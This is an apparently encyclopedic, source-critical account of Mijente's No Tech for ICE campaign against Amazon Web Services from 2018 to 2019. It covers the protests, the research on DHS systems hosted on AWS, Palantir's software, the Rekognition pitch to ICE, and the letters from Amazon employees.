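# Mijente's campaign against Amazon Web Services over hosting for ICE

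## The campaign and its protests at Amazon sites, 2018–2019

No Tech for ICE is a campaign to make technology companies stop working with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests, detains and deports people inside the United States. Mijente, a Latino organising group, launched it in 2018, with Amazon among its first targets. Over the next two years, Mijente and a changing set of allies asked Amazon to stop hosting data systems for ICE and its parent department, drop the ICE contractor Palantir as a customer, and stop offering facial recognition to police and immigration agencies.

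ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which also includes the border agency, Customs and Border Protection. Palantir is a data analysis company whose software ICE uses to manage cases and search records. Amazon is involved through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. AWS products include Rekognition, a service that analyses images and video and can match a face against a stored collection of faces.

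Hosting means running another organisation's software, or storing its data, on the host's computers. ICE uses Palantir's software, which runs on Amazon's computers. Amazon needs no contract with ICE for this, because ICE pays Palantir and Palantir pays Amazon. A demand that Amazon "cut ties with ICE" could therefore mean ending its contracts with the government or its contract with Palantir, and protesters used the phrase for both.

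Mijente had organised against deportations for years before it took up cloud computing. In *The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations* (Batista, 2025), Mijente recalls, seven years later, noticing that ICE was picking people up in sanctuary cities, which limit their own cooperation with the agency, and that the information behind the arrests still seemed to come from the city and county. By this account, the group came to believe that technology companies and data brokers were passing that information to ICE. Mijente's campaign website names Palantir, Northrop Grumman, Microsoft and Salesforce as targets alongside Amazon, and describes a mix of research, public education, direct action and organising among tech workers and students.

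The Immigrant Defense Project's flyer *Amazon* explained why the campaign targeted the company. Latino Rebels (2018) carried a text with nearly the same wording on 23 October 2018, so the reasoning dates from the time. Campaigners held that Amazon had an "outsized share" in building what they called the deportation machine, because so much of the government's data sat on its servers. They also thought Amazon was easier to hurt than a pure contractor, because it has a brand to protect and depends on consumers, including millions of Latinos, whereas Palantir has no shoppers to lose. Mijente's *Tell Amazon* (2018), a petition to Amazon's chief executive Jeff Bezos, also cited a precedent. Amazon had just raised its minimum wage to $15 an hour, which Mijente credited to a major public campaign.

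### Petitions and the first protests, 2018

Mijente's campaign began with Palantir. Its petition *Tell Amazon Stop Storing Information for ICE* is undated, but comes from some time after June 2018, when Amazon employees wrote to Bezos with a similar request. The petition argues that Palantir had a $53 million contract with ICE for software that helped the agency build profiles of immigrants, that ICE would be "crippled" without Palantir, and that Palantir could not help ICE without Amazon. The last claim looks the weakest, since other companies also rent out servers. But the petition also argues that a company paid to host the software shares responsibility for its use, and that claim doesn't depend on whether Palantir could have moved to another host.

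On 23 October 2018 Mijente, the Immigrant Defense Project and the National Immigration Project published *Who's Behind ICE?*, with research by Empower LLC. They argued that Amazon's role extended well beyond Palantir to DHS's own systems. Mijente broadened its demand accordingly, opening a petition the same day that told Amazon to drop all its contracts with DHS. The petition had 500 signatures by that evening and 5,000 by 26 November, a small number compared with later totals.

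In June 2018, before Mijente's protests at Amazon sites, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its allies delivered more than 150,000 signatures to the company's Seattle headquarters, along with a letter from nearly 70 organisations and another from Amazon shareholders. The ACLU's *Over 150,000 People Tell Amazon* shows that this campaign was about governments' use of face surveillance, especially by police.

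The first blockade of an Amazon shop over ICE came on 10 July 2018, when Movimiento Cosecha, an immigrant rights group, blocked the entrance of the company's bookshop in midtown Manhattan until staff closed it and turned off the lights. Whether police arrested anyone is unclear. In Cosecha's *Dozens of immigrant rights activists occupy Amazon Store in NYC*, a press release, the group announced six arrests. In Mic's *Protesters shut down NYC Amazon store over company selling surveillance equipment*, the Cosecha organiser Vera Parra said there were none, and Parra was one of the two press contacts on the release. (Mic's report needs some care too. It has 150,000 Amazon employees signing a letter against facial recognition, apparently a confusion with the ACLU's public petition.)

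Cosecha returned on 31 July with Science for the People, which had already been picketing alongside Microsoft workers. About a hundred people marched from Microsoft's offices to Salesforce's tower and on to the same bookshop, where six of them sat down in front of the entrance. Police blocked off the pavement ten minutes later, played a recorded warning and arrested all six, according to Gizmodo's *Six Arrested at Amazon Store Amid Anti-ICE Protest in NYC*. Cosecha had called for protests in ten cities that day. Mijente did not organise the New York march, but Ramirez (2018), in *On the march against tech company complicity*, saw the evening as a step towards the "tech-immigrant alliance" that Mijente's co-founder Marisa Franco had recently spoken of.

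Mijente itself protested at an Amazon site on Halloween, eight days after the report came out. News had broken that week that Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE. A small crowd, many in Bezos masks, gathered at the Spheres, the glass domes at Amazon's Seattle headquarters. MyNorthwest's *Protesters mock Jeff Bezos, denounce Amazon’s relationship with ICE* (2018) put the turnout at 50 to 60, while Leigh (2018), in *Amazon gets heat over sales to ICE*, counted 75. Reports also differ on who organised the protest. Leigh credits the Washington State group Northwest Detention Center Resistance (NWDC Resistance) and mentions Mijente only among the speakers. Democracy Now!'s *Seattle* (2018) names both groups as organisers, and Gizmodo described the protesters as mainly affiliated with the two of them. The protest is safest described as a joint one with a strong local partner. ACLU of Washington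 (2018) advertised it, urging Amazon to cancel its contracts with ICE, Palantir and any police force that would use its services against communities of colour.

Jacinta González, a senior campaign organiser at Mijente, told Gizmodo that Bezos was making billions from President Trump's agenda. Maru Mora-Villalpando of NWDC Resistance had gone public as an undocumented immigrant in 2014. ICE opened deportation proceedings against her in December 2017, and she believed the agency meant to intimidate her. An ICE spokesperson replied that she was in proceedings because she had violated immigration law, and that the agency "does not retaliate in any way". Mora-Villalpando said the protesters had nothing against Amazon's workers and would follow their lead.

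In the last protest of 2018, on 26 November, opponents of Amazon's planned headquarters in Queens walked into the company's Manhattan bookshop. The 50 to 75 protesters stayed about half an hour, and WABC's *Demonstrators take over Manhattan Amazon store in protest of Queens HQ* (2018) reported that customers "basically ignored all the chanting". The protesters' main grievance was a $3 billion subsidy, but Shoot (2018), in *On Cyber Monday, New Yorkers Protest Amazon’s New HQ2*, also recorded objections to Amazon's work with ICE. Make the Road New York, an immigrant rights organisation, was there and publicised both complaints, and eight months later it was leading the ICE protests in the city.

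### The AWS Summit in New York, 11 July 2019

AWS held its yearly New York customer conference in 2019 shortly before the Sunday when ICE was expected to start raids across the country, including in New York. WABC reported that before nine in the morning, demonstrators briefly closed 11th Avenue at 34th Street, beside the Javits Center, the conference venue. Make the Road New York said more than 500 people protested outside. They displayed photographs of immigrants who had died in US custody or on the way to seek refuge, and planned a human chain to represent the "invisible backbone" they said Amazon supplied, according to Common Dreams' *At Amazon's Annual Summit, Hundreds Demand Tech Giant Stop Providing 'Invisible Backbone'* (2019).

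About thirty more protesters had got into the hall, where Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, was giving the keynote. At different points in the speech, people stood up in different parts of the audience and shouted until security led them away. A tech worker asked how much longer Amazon would "have blood on your hands". A second group, also led by a tech worker, interrupted soon afterwards, and others chanted "Cut ties with ICE!" Some played recordings of crying children, and a woman told the audience that the children had been separated from their families at the border.

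Vogels paused at each interruption and then continued. CRN's *Activists Protesting Amazon's ICE Ties Disrupt AWS Summit New York* quotes him telling the protesters that he was "more than willing to have a conversation", but that perhaps they should let him finish first. He later said, "We'll all get our voices heard." AWS issued a statement calling for responsible use of technology and clearer law on artificial intelligence.

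Mijente had chosen Amazon as a target because of its shoppers, but shoppers had little reason to attend a cloud computing conference, so the protest there addressed a different audience. An organiser with Jews for Racial and Economic Justice, whom Common Dreams identifies only as Susannah, said afterwards that the group had been shouting at AWS's clients and workers to tell them they had a choice about remaining complicit. Some Amazon employees were already making the same argument. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech* reported that employees recirculated their 2018 petition inside the company that same week.

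Make the Road New York and New York Communities for Change were the main leaders of that month's protests, according to the Center for Popular Democracy's *CPD Network Leads Charge Against Amazon for Ties to ICE*. Both groups belong to the center's network, so it had an interest in crediting them, but Common Dreams gives them the same role. Mijente was a member of the coalition. Other members included Jews for Racial and Economic Justice, the Democratic Socialists of America and the Tech Workers Coalition, a collective of people in the tech industry, according to The Guardian's *Protesters demand Amazon break ties with Ice and Homeland Security* (2019). The Guardian also reported that Amazon warehouse workers were in the crowd. Beyra Reyes, a member of New York Communities for Change who had been in ICE detention, spoke of losing her job and apartment and going months without seeing her children.

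### Prime Day, 14–16 July 2019

Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, ran on Monday 15 and Tuesday 16 July in 2019. It had brought in more than $4 billion the year before. The organisers planned to encourage workers to strike and shoppers to stay away, which was the consumer pressure Mijente had described in 2018.

Members of Make the Road New Jersey started a day early, on the Sunday, with a rally at Amazon's warehouse in Elizabeth. They then crossed the street to the Elizabeth Detention Center, where ICE was holding more than 300 people. The group reported that hundreds of immigrant families took part and that a petition had more than 200,000 signatures. Both figures come from its own press release, which Insider NJ published as *Immigrant Families Hold Amazon to the Fire for Ties with ICE*.

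On Monday around a hundred people brought boxes of petitions to the Manhattan building where Bezos had an $80 million apartment. The boxes had Amazon's smile printed upside down. They also held a foil blanket of the kind detained migrants slept under and bottles of fake urine, a reference to reports that warehouse staff had no time to use the toilet. New York Communities for Change and others led the protest, and González spoke for Mijente. Gizmodo's reporter wrote that, after some negotiation with police and building security, five people went a few feet into the vestibule and left the delivery there, but the Center for Popular Democracy wrote that the coalition "occupied the lobby". The crowd then walked to Amazon's offices on 34th Street with a second set of petitions, and the company declined to send anyone down to collect them.

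In Seattle, La Resistencia, whose spokesperson was now Mora-Villalpando, and the local group Puget Sound Sage called a rally at Amazon's Spheres. The Star's *Protesters petition Amazon to stop selling technology to ICE* (2019) reported that several dozen people attended. Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington warned them that ICE had asked for face searches of driver's licence photographs in Washington and other states, and that Amazon had offered the agency Rekognition.

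Bay Resistance, San Francisco Rising, Causa Justa and other groups protested outside Amazon's downtown San Francisco office on the same day. KQED's *On Prime Day, Activists in San Francisco Demand Amazon Cut Ties* reported that they wanted the company to stop working with local police as well as ICE, and to treat its workers better. On Tuesday the For Us, Not Amazon coalition chanted "No tech for ICE" outside Bezos's house in Washington. It also protested about warehouse conditions, housing near Amazon's new Virginia offices and Bezos's wealth, according to WTOP's *Prime Day protesters chant, leave boxes at Jeff Bezos’ DC home* (2019). Mijente said its members were among those who delivered petitions that week, but local organisations ran these protests.

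Published totals for the petition's signatures range from 200,000 to 275,000. City & State New York's *Protesters hit Amazon over facial recognition, ICE ties* (2019) gave 250,000 before the Manhattan delivery. Democracy Now!'s *Workers and Activists Protest Amazon, Calling for an End to Labor Abuses* (2019) reported over 270,000 in Seattle, and Gizmodo reported 275,000 in New York. In an update to its own petition a week later, Mijente wrote that it and partner organisations had delivered "over 200,000".

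Gizmodo reported that the 275,000 signatures came from seven petitions, each with its own demands, some about cloud contracts and some about facial recognition. The totals probably differ because groups counted different petitions. The demands also varied by city. Seattle Indivisible's *Boycott Amazon Prime Day* (2019) invited people to help deliver 200,000 signatures against selling facial recognition to ICE and did not mention hosting. Daily Kos, the liberal website, said many of the signatures came from its own readers.

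These figures don't show how many people asked Amazon to stop hosting ICE's data. They also can't be added together, because one person could sign several petitions and activists presented overlapping collections in several cities. Mijente's share is probably small, though nobody gave a breakdown. Even Mijente's *Tell Jeff Bezos & Amazon*, a Prime Day letter on the group's petition site, carries the names of six other organisations but not Mijente's.

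### August to December 2019

Jewish groups organised the two largest sit-ins of the following months. On 11 August, Jews for Racial and Economic Justice marched to the Manhattan bookshop with synagogues and other Jewish organisations. It was Tisha B'Av, a day of fasting and mourning for the destruction of the Temples in Jerusalem. Protesters sat on the shop floor, prayed, and read aloud from the Book of Lamentations and the words of detained immigrants. Gizmodo's *Dozens Arrested at #JewsAgainstICE Protest at Amazon* (2019) cites an organiser's estimate of around 1,000 people. Police arrested about 40 protesters, including rabbis and the city councilman Brad Lander; Fox Business' *Amazon protesters take over New York store in anti-ICE rally* gives the figure as 44. Mijente was not on the list of participating organisations that Jews for Racial and Economic Justice gave to Gizmodo.

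Never Again Action, a Jewish activist group that had been protesting at detention centres, took the same complaint to Amazon's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 5 September. Several hundred people marched there from Boston's Holocaust memorial, and about 200 gathered in and around the lobby, where police arrested twelve for trespassing. Speakers compared Amazon with IBM, whose machines had processed data for Nazi Germany. One of them, Ari Fertig, said in WGBH's *12 Arrested in Protest at Amazon Office in Cambridge* (2019) that ICE and the Nazis were not equivalent, but that people should learn from history without having to repeat it.

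On 12 August, between the two sit-ins, a group of current and former employees trying to unionise Amazon's Whole Foods chain published a letter titled *We're Whole Foods aka Amazon Employees*. The group, Whole Worker, told Bezos to end all business with Palantir and to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. It had little faith in shaming the company, so it appealed mainly to the staff who "control the levers inside Amazon", asking them to stop the machine themselves.

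The musicians' boycott, No Music for ICE, began in late October, after AWS announced a festival called Intersect for 6 and 7 December in Las Vegas. The signers pledged to stay away from Amazon's events until it dropped its contracts with DHS and with companies that work with ICE. Vice's *All These Musicians and a Guy From Fugazi Are Boycotting Amazon* counted about 175 names at the start, and *With ‘No Music for ICE,’ 1,000 Artists Boycott Amazon* (Reilly, 2019) reported 1,000 by 30 October. When the list stood at just over 800, Hyperallergic's *Over 800 Musicians Boycott Amazon Events Due to Company's Ties with ICE* (2019) noted that none of the festival's headliners, including Foo Fighters and Beck, had signed. Musicians such as Sadie Dupuis and Joey La Neve DeFrancesco organised the letter with help from the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Mijente's part was a supporting statement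 from González.

The year's last protest, in December, was much smaller. Ten people blocked the delivery vans at an Amazon distribution hub in Walker, Michigan, for about ten minutes, until police arrived. Drivers yelled at them, and some steered onto the pavement to get past. Michigan Public's *Immigration activists urge Amazon to stop cooperating with ICE* (2019) explained the protest by saying that ICE "allegedly" used Amazon's facial recognition software to track immigrants.

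## The campaigners' case: what Amazon supplied or offered to ICE

Mijente and its allies argued that ICE used large, linked databases to find and deport people, and that these databases ran on AWS or were moving there. They concluded that Amazon was helping ICE deport people and could hinder the agency by withdrawing. They separately objected to Rekognition, which Amazon had offered to ICE.

ICE relies heavily on databases. It has two main divisions: Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates crime, and Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), which detains and deports people. HSI keeps its cases in Investigative Case Management (ICM), a system built by Palantir. According to ICE funding documents cited in The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump’s Deportation Machine* (2017), an agent can use ICM to search many agencies' records at once and find a person's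 relatives, employer, phone records and immigration history. The agent then builds a case in the same system, where colleagues can still find it after it closes. ICE wanted the system to support 10,000 simultaneous users and classed it as "mission critical".

*Amazon Met With ICE Officials to Market Its Facial Recognition Product* (Guliani, 2018) describes how the government compares the fingerprints of people arrested by local police with immigration records. If ICE believes that someone is undocumented, it can ask the jail to hold that person for another 48 hours. ICE made more than 142,000 such requests in 2017.

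It is much harder to say how many deportations depend on any one system. MIT Technology Review reported that ICE arrests rose 42% in the first nine months of the Trump administration, and that activists thought ICM was fuelling the enforcement. But ICM became fully operational only in August 2017, late in that period, according to ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), a contracting document. Trump had also come to office promising mass deportations, so arrests would probably have risen anyway. The Intercept pointed out that deportations had reached record numbers under President Obama.

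### What the researchers found on Amazon's cloud

Mijente, the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project wrote the seven-page summary that opens *Who's Behind ICE?*. Empower LLC, a research firm, produced the much longer study behind it. The groups wrote that they had commissioned Empower, but according to a note in the study, the Ford Foundation commissioned it for the three groups to use. Empower worked mainly from government and company records, including contracts, DHS privacy assessments, technology budgets and lobbying filings. The study's footnotes give contract numbers, so readers can check many of the claims. The research ended on 23 August 2018, two months before publication.

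This is how Empower described the main systems at that date:

| System | Purpose | Connection with AWS |
|---|---|---|
| ICM (ICE) | HSI's investigations | Moving to AWS in full |
| SEVIS (ICE) | Tracking foreign students and exchange visitors | Moving to AWS |
| IDENT (DHS) | Fingerprints, faces and irises | Backup on AWS |
| HART (DHS) | Planned replacement for IDENT | Cloud-based, host undisclosed |
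| Biometric Entry-Exit (Customs and Border Protection, CBP) | Checking travellers' identities at the border | At least partly on AWS |
| Core systems of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) | Immigration applications | Fully on AWS |
| Enforcement Integrated Database (ICE) | ERO's arrests, detentions and deportations | Not on Empower's list of cloud systems |

The last row weakens the campaign's case, because ERO carries out most deportations. The systems that AWS hosted in full belonged to USCIS, which handles applications and makes no arrests in the field, though ICE and CBP can see most of its records. ICM is therefore the campaign's best example, because it was moving to AWS and exchanged data with ERO's database, and ICE agents used it every day.

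HART is weaker evidence. Northrop Grumman was developing it under a contract worth more than $94 million, and nobody had disclosed which company would host it. A 2024 order listed by the contract-tracking site HigherGov shows that DHS's biometric office later bought AWS services, but campaigners could not have known that in 2018.

### Why Amazon's share is hard to measure

DHS agencies usually buy cloud services from resellers, and the public contract doesn't always name the cloud company. ICM is one of the clearer cases. ICE had a $22.7 million contract with Four Points Technology, a reseller in Virginia, for hosting on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for government work. So ICE's money reached Amazon through a reseller as well as through Palantir.

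The report's researchers told MIT Technology Review that Palantir was paying Amazon about $600,000 a month for servers, or $7.2 million a year. DHS's budget papers for fiscal year 2019 listed $6.3 million for cloud spending on the ICM programme. The two figures are close enough that they could describe the same hosting, but ICE and Palantir may have been paying for different things. Either sum was tiny for AWS, which by then took in more than $6 billion a quarter.

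Empower's researchers said they could not properly measure how much DHS had moved to each provider, so they searched the federal spending database for company names. They found considerably more DHS hosting contracts that mentioned Amazon than any rival. This is decent evidence that Amazon was the leading host, though the search counted contracts rather than data or money. The government's own list of approved cloud services was even less useful, because its only entry for ICE was CGI Federal at a time when ICE was moving its main systems to Amazon.

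### Where the summary goes beyond the research

The groups wrote in their summary that Amazon was "serving as DHS's database" for case management and for the biometric data of 230 million people. IDENT did hold nearly that many identities, but Empower found only that DHS backed it up on AWS. A backup still puts sensitive data on Amazon's servers, so the privacy concern remains. It is weaker support for the claim that Amazon had leverage, because losing a backup would not stop agents from searching fingerprints. MIT Technology Review nevertheless reported that AWS hosted the data, and Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* repeated Mijente's wording.

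Two smaller claims also went beyond what Empower had written. The summary lists COPLINK, a program that more than 5,100 police agencies used to share records, as hosted on AWS. Empower had written that it was hosted on a cloud in Arizona run by Nlets, a police data network, and had described its owner as a partner of AWS. The groups also expected all of DHS's technology to be in the cloud within a couple of years, while Empower had written "most".

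A cloud service needs a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before a federal agency can use it. Amazon has 204 authorisations and Microsoft 150 in the study's summary, but a table in the same study has 174 and 132. Mijente's Jacinta González repeated the figure of 204 on Democracy Now!. The researchers may have counted on different days, but they did not explain the gap. Amazon comes first on both counts, so any mistake changes little. An authorisation allows agencies to use a service, but doesn't show how much they use it.

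The budget figure has bigger problems. The groups wrote that about 10% of DHS's $44 billion budget went on data management, which would be $4.4 billion. Empower gave $6.8 billion, or 9.4% of the budget projected for fiscal year 2019, which implies a total of about $72 billion. Someone apparently rounded Empower's percentage and applied it to a different budget. The groups gave no year or source for the $44 billion, which may exclude fee income and other money that Congress does not vote on each year. Empower's $6.8 billion would be 15% of $44 billion.

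"Data management" is also the wrong name for the $6.8 billion, which covers all of DHS's information technology, including camera towers on the border. DHS had earmarked only $141.6 million of it, about 2%, for cloud services from any provider. (Empower mistakenly gave the share as 0.2%.) The true amount was probably higher, because some systems used cloud services without reporting the cost separately.

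Amazon did not dispute any of this in public at the time. Its spokesperson had no comment when MIT Technology Review presented the findings.

### Did Palantir's software serve deportation?

Hosting ICM is more serious if ICE used it to deport people, and Palantir denied that its work had this purpose. In a statement quoted in The Intercept's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019), the company said its client was HSI, which investigates cross-border crime, and added, "We do not work for E.R.O."

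Palantir (2022) kept to this position in a letter responding to a later report on ICE surveillance. It wrote that it had no contract or other formal relationship with ERO, and that ERO and HSI had different staff, operations and information systems. It said it was proud of supporting HSI, whose investigations covered war crimes, sex trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children.

In a June 2016 privacy filing on ICM, DHS had already said that HSI was the main user but that "ERO also uses ICM data to inform its civil cases". ICE's lawyers also used the system in deportation proceedings. ERO still managed its own civil cases elsewhere, and the 2014 planning documents did not mention ERO, so it seems to have gained access later. Palantir's statement about its contracts could therefore be true even though deportation officers used its software.

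In May 2019 Mijente drew attention to an ICE plan from May 2017, which the American Immigration Council and other groups had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The plan set out a joint operation by ICE's investigative and deportation branches, HSI and ERO, against people suspected of paying smugglers to bring children across the border. It recommended that agents use ICM, ICE's case management system, to record each child who arrived alone. If they learned enough about the child's parents or relatives, they would send a linked case through ICM to a local team of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers. The team would interview the family, seek criminal charges where it could, and arrest "anybody encountered during the inquiry who is out of status".

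ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal, and 38 prosecutions. In *Palantir Played Key Role in Arresting Families for Deportation, Document Shows*, Chavez (2019) wrote for Mijente that ICE had arrested all 443 "solely for being undocumented", which can't be right for the 35 criminal arrests. But she acknowledged that nobody knew how many of the 443 were relatives of the children.

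Palantir answered that HSI agents would have been expected to log their part in the operation in ICM, but that it could not say what they had done. Palantir thus more or less conceded the campaigners' main point. The leads went through ICM, and most of the arrests that followed were for civil immigration violations.

Even without ERO's involvement, HSI's criminal work was not clearly separate from deportation, because HSI also makes immigration arrests. In emails that WNYC obtained for *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace*, a supervisor told HSI team leaders to use the mobile version of FALCON, Palantir's search and analysis tool, during workplace operations in New York. Two days after the briefing for those operations, ICE raided nearly a hundred 7-Eleven shops across the country. Civil arrests at workplaces rose from 172 to 1,525 in a year. ICE had also planned to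 give FALCON users access to ERO's database, according to one of its contracting documents.

So Palantir's defence is accurate about its contracts but not about how its software was used. By December 2025 the company had given up even the narrower position, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Palantir's software was helping ICE track and deport undocumented immigrants.

The evidence against Amazon is less direct. FALCON is not on Empower's list of systems in Amazon's cloud. ICM was still moving there in August 2018, more than a year after ICE planned the operation against the children's relatives, and some parts of the programme remained in a DHS data centre in Mississippi. Amazon's servers may have been used in that operation, but neither the plan nor Empower's research establishes it. The campaign had stronger evidence about what AWS would host from then on.

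### The Rekognition pitch

The best evidence that Amazon dealt directly with ICE came from the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, on the same day that *Who's Behind ICE?* came out. The watchdog's article in The Daily Beast, *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*, used emails that the group had requested from ICE. In June 2018, ICE officials met AWS staff in Redwood City, California, at an office of McKinsey, a consulting firm then working for ICE.

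On 15 June an Amazon salesperson wrote to HSI with a list of next steps, including a workshop on an unspecified "big HSI problem" and Rekognition's ability to tag and analyse video. The salesperson also thanked the agency for its interest in using AWS "to support ICE and the HSI mission". On 31 July an Amazon representative sent ICE a link to the company's reply to the ACLU, thinking it might be useful for ICE's "ongoing effort". The ACLU's test of Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

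Amazon confirmed the discussions after the article appeared. It described the June event as one of several "boot camps" that McKinsey had sponsored for technology companies, and said it had followed up with customers who wanted to know more, including ICE. Amazon therefore offered Rekognition to ICE after the ACLU had made the software's sale to police controversial.

The evidence suggests that ICE had not bought Rekognition. An ICE spokesman told The Seattle Times that the agency had no contract to buy it (Day, 2018, *Amazon officials pitched their facial recognition software to ICE*). He added that HSI had used facial recognition in the past in cases of fraud, identity theft and child exploitation.

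The evidence on whether ICE bought the software is incomplete. ICE's statement to The Daily Beast relied on public procurement data, which is not conclusive because Amazon sells through resellers. In responding to the watchdog, ICE did not search ERO's records, and it released Amazon's emails without its own side of the correspondence. It also said that ERO might have access to tools that HSI acquired, so a sale to HSI's investigators could have reached ERO's deportation officers. These gaps leave the question open, but they are not evidence of a purchase. The Michigan protesters' claim that ICE was already using the software went beyond what these documents show.

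### Could ICE have managed without Amazon?

DHS's plans suggest that Palantir could help ICE without Amazon, contrary to what Mijente's petition had claimed. In May 2018 the department's chief information officer, John Zangardi, described a "multi-cloud strategy", and 22 cloud companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, were already authorised to work with some part of the department.

Amazon's competitors also wanted ICE's business. When ICE later sought a new cloud contract, it first required every bid to include both AWS and Microsoft Azure. Oracle and one of its resellers protested their exclusion, and ICE cancelled the tender and started again, according to Washington Technology's *Veteran-owned firm wins $341M ICE cloud services award* (2022). This was three or four years after the campaign began, but it is hard to imagine these companies turning down the work in 2018.

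Moving to another host would be harder than finding one, however. ICE had hired at least two firms besides the reseller to help move ICM to AWS. The sensitivity of law enforcement data also limits the choice of host. Amazon held 62% of the federal authorisations at the highest security level, MIT Technology Review reported. Agencies also come to depend on a host over time. CBP (2023) called AWS "the base level computing power for a multitude of mission critical applications" to explain why it had placed a short-term order without competition. A bid protest had delayed the main contract, and CBP was not willing to let the service lapse for even a few months.

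Palantir was much harder to replace than Amazon, because ICE could have run the same software on another company's machines. In 2019 ICE justified a $49.9 million award to Palantir by saying that nobody else could maintain ICM, since Palantir owned the source code and did not license it to others. Four firms had answered ICE's request for information, and none met its requirements. ICE had a strong incentive to say this, because it was defending an award made without open competition, and it admitted that other companies sold case management software. But to switch, it would have had to build or buy a new system and move its cases across.

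Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what Amazon's withdrawal would have cost ICE. On this evidence, an orderly exit would probably have meant migration costs and months of disruption, after which ICM would have worked much as before. A sudden exit could have done more damage, especially at USCIS. The damage would have lasted only if the other large cloud companies had also refused the work, which would explain why Mijente pressured Microsoft and Salesforce at the same time.

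## Amazon employees' letters and the company's answer

Some Amazon employees objected to the company's work with ICE months before *Who's Behind ICE?* came out. In June 2018 they posted a letter to Jeff Bezos on Amazon's internal wiki, and both The Hill, in *Amazon employees protest sale of facial recognition tech to law enforcement*, and Gizmodo reported on it. The ACLU had just revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police, and the government was separating children from their parents at the border. The employees made three demands:

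- Stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement.
- Stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and any other Amazon partner that enables ICE.
- Disclose which police agencies, and which companies supporting them, use Amazon's services, and how.

Disclosure would have helped the campaign's researchers, who struggled to measure Amazon's share of DHS hosting, though it was not among Mijente's main demands. The employees wanted Amazon to drop Palantir and similar partners, but didn't ask it to stop hosting DHS's own systems, a demand Mijente made that October. They would probably have objected to direct hosting as well, since they wrote that they refused "to build the platform that powers ICE".

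In the letter, employees compared Amazon with IBM, whose systems Nazi Germany had used. They wrote that IBM had not taken responsibility and that "by the time their role was understood, it was too late". The argument is that if a supplier waits until it knows everything about how a customer uses its products, it may find out too late to stop the harm. This doesn't depend on ICE being comparable to the Nazis.

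In *Amazon employees demand stopping face-recognition contract with federal government* (2018), a TechSparx blog post that reprinted the letter, the software engineer David Herron pointed out that video recognition software was available as open source and that Palantir surely had the staff to build its own version of Rekognition. Amazon's refusal might therefore delay a customer and add to its expenses without stopping it. But the employees also demanded "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used", which they could want even if somebody else would build the same thing.

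### Who signed, and the October essay

ID Tech Wire noted that the number of signers was at first undisclosed. *Shock, Anger, Disappointment* (Dissent, 2018) quoted a report by Trevor Timm that put it at more than 100 in June and more than 450 by October. By July 2019 the organisers claimed over 500, about 0.1% of Amazon's workforce of more than 500,000. That comparison is a little unfair, because many employees worked in warehouses and had no access to AWS's internal discussions. Still, thousands of Amazon staff signed a petition on climate change in the same period, so this cause attracted fewer people.

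On 16 October 2018 an anonymous employee made the case publicly in an essay on Medium. Medium verified that the writer worked at Amazon, according to a report by The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Worker Pushes Bezos To Stop Selling Facial Recognition Tech To Police*. The writer argued that governments had used surveillance tools in ways that did the most harm to "communities of color, immigrants, and people exercising their First Amendment rights", and wanted Amazon to withdraw Rekognition from police as a first step. Privacy International's *Amazon employees protest Amazon’s failure to adequately consider human impacts* also lists a request for more employee oversight of ethical decisions.

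Business Insider reported that the 450 employees had written to Bezos "a few weeks ago" and received no reply. Since the letter dates from June, the organisers had probably delivered it again with more names. *450 Amazon employees protest facial recognition software being sold to police* (Carbone, 2018) noted that the essay also criticised Bezos, who had defended working with the Pentagon at a conference the day before.

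### How the letters were linked to Mijente's campaign

The employees and Mijente wanted similar things from Amazon, but there is no evidence that they organised together. The June letter cited the ACLU and the July 2019 letter cited protests by workers at Wayfair, Microsoft and Salesforce, but neither mentioned Mijente. The shared demands are weak evidence of coordination, because ICRAC, a group of experts concerned with robotic weapons, also called on Amazon to stop supplying facial recognition to police and to cancel Palantir's cloud contracts.

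Mijente's campaign also had loose connections to the employees' letters. It openly tried to organise tech workers, and Maru Mora-Villalpando had promised at the Halloween protest to follow the lead of Amazon's employees. Tech workers led some of the interruptions at the AWS Summit in New York on 11 July 2019. Collective Action in Tech (2019), a database of worker protests, gives the same date for the employees' second letter, which they emailed to AWS mailing lists.

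Both groups were reacting to the same news, which may explain the timing. Sources inside Amazon told BuzzFeed News that reports of poor conditions in detention centres and threats of deportations had inspired the email. The accounts of the summit describe the hecklers as tech workers but do not identify any of them as Amazon employees.

The employees already used the name We Won't Build It for their mailing list. On 29 July they began using it on Twitter, where they introduced themselves as Amazon workers and repeated the IBM comparison, according to Packt Hub (2019). Coda Story's *Amazon employees launch new campaign calling for more accountability* reported that they also repeated the demand for a list of police customers. A group of Google employees who supported them put the number of signers at 600 "and counting".

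### Had Palantir broken Amazon's rules?

In their July 2019 letter, the employees asked Amazon to enforce AWS's Acceptable Use Policy, which barred customers from violating the rights of others or harming Amazon's reputation. They argued that Palantir's work for ICE did both. AWS had removed WikiLeaks for putting people in danger. The employees thought Palantir's conduct was worse and concluded that AWS should remove it too. They also wanted Amazon to publicly condemn ICE's detention camps, mass raids and deportations.

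They had the policy's wording right. AWS attached the September 2016 version to its *AWS Customer Access Terms* (2020), the conditions for federal agencies that buy through a reseller. That version forbade breaking the law, infringing other people's rights, and doing anything that might harm other people or AWS's operations or reputation.

The employees also had good reason to treat ICE's conduct as Palantir's responsibility. AWS's usual terms require customers to make sure that the people using their software comply with the policy. Unless Palantir had negotiated different terms, it could not have defended itself by saying that ICE, not Palantir, detained people.

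#### Can lawful deportation violate "the rights of others"?

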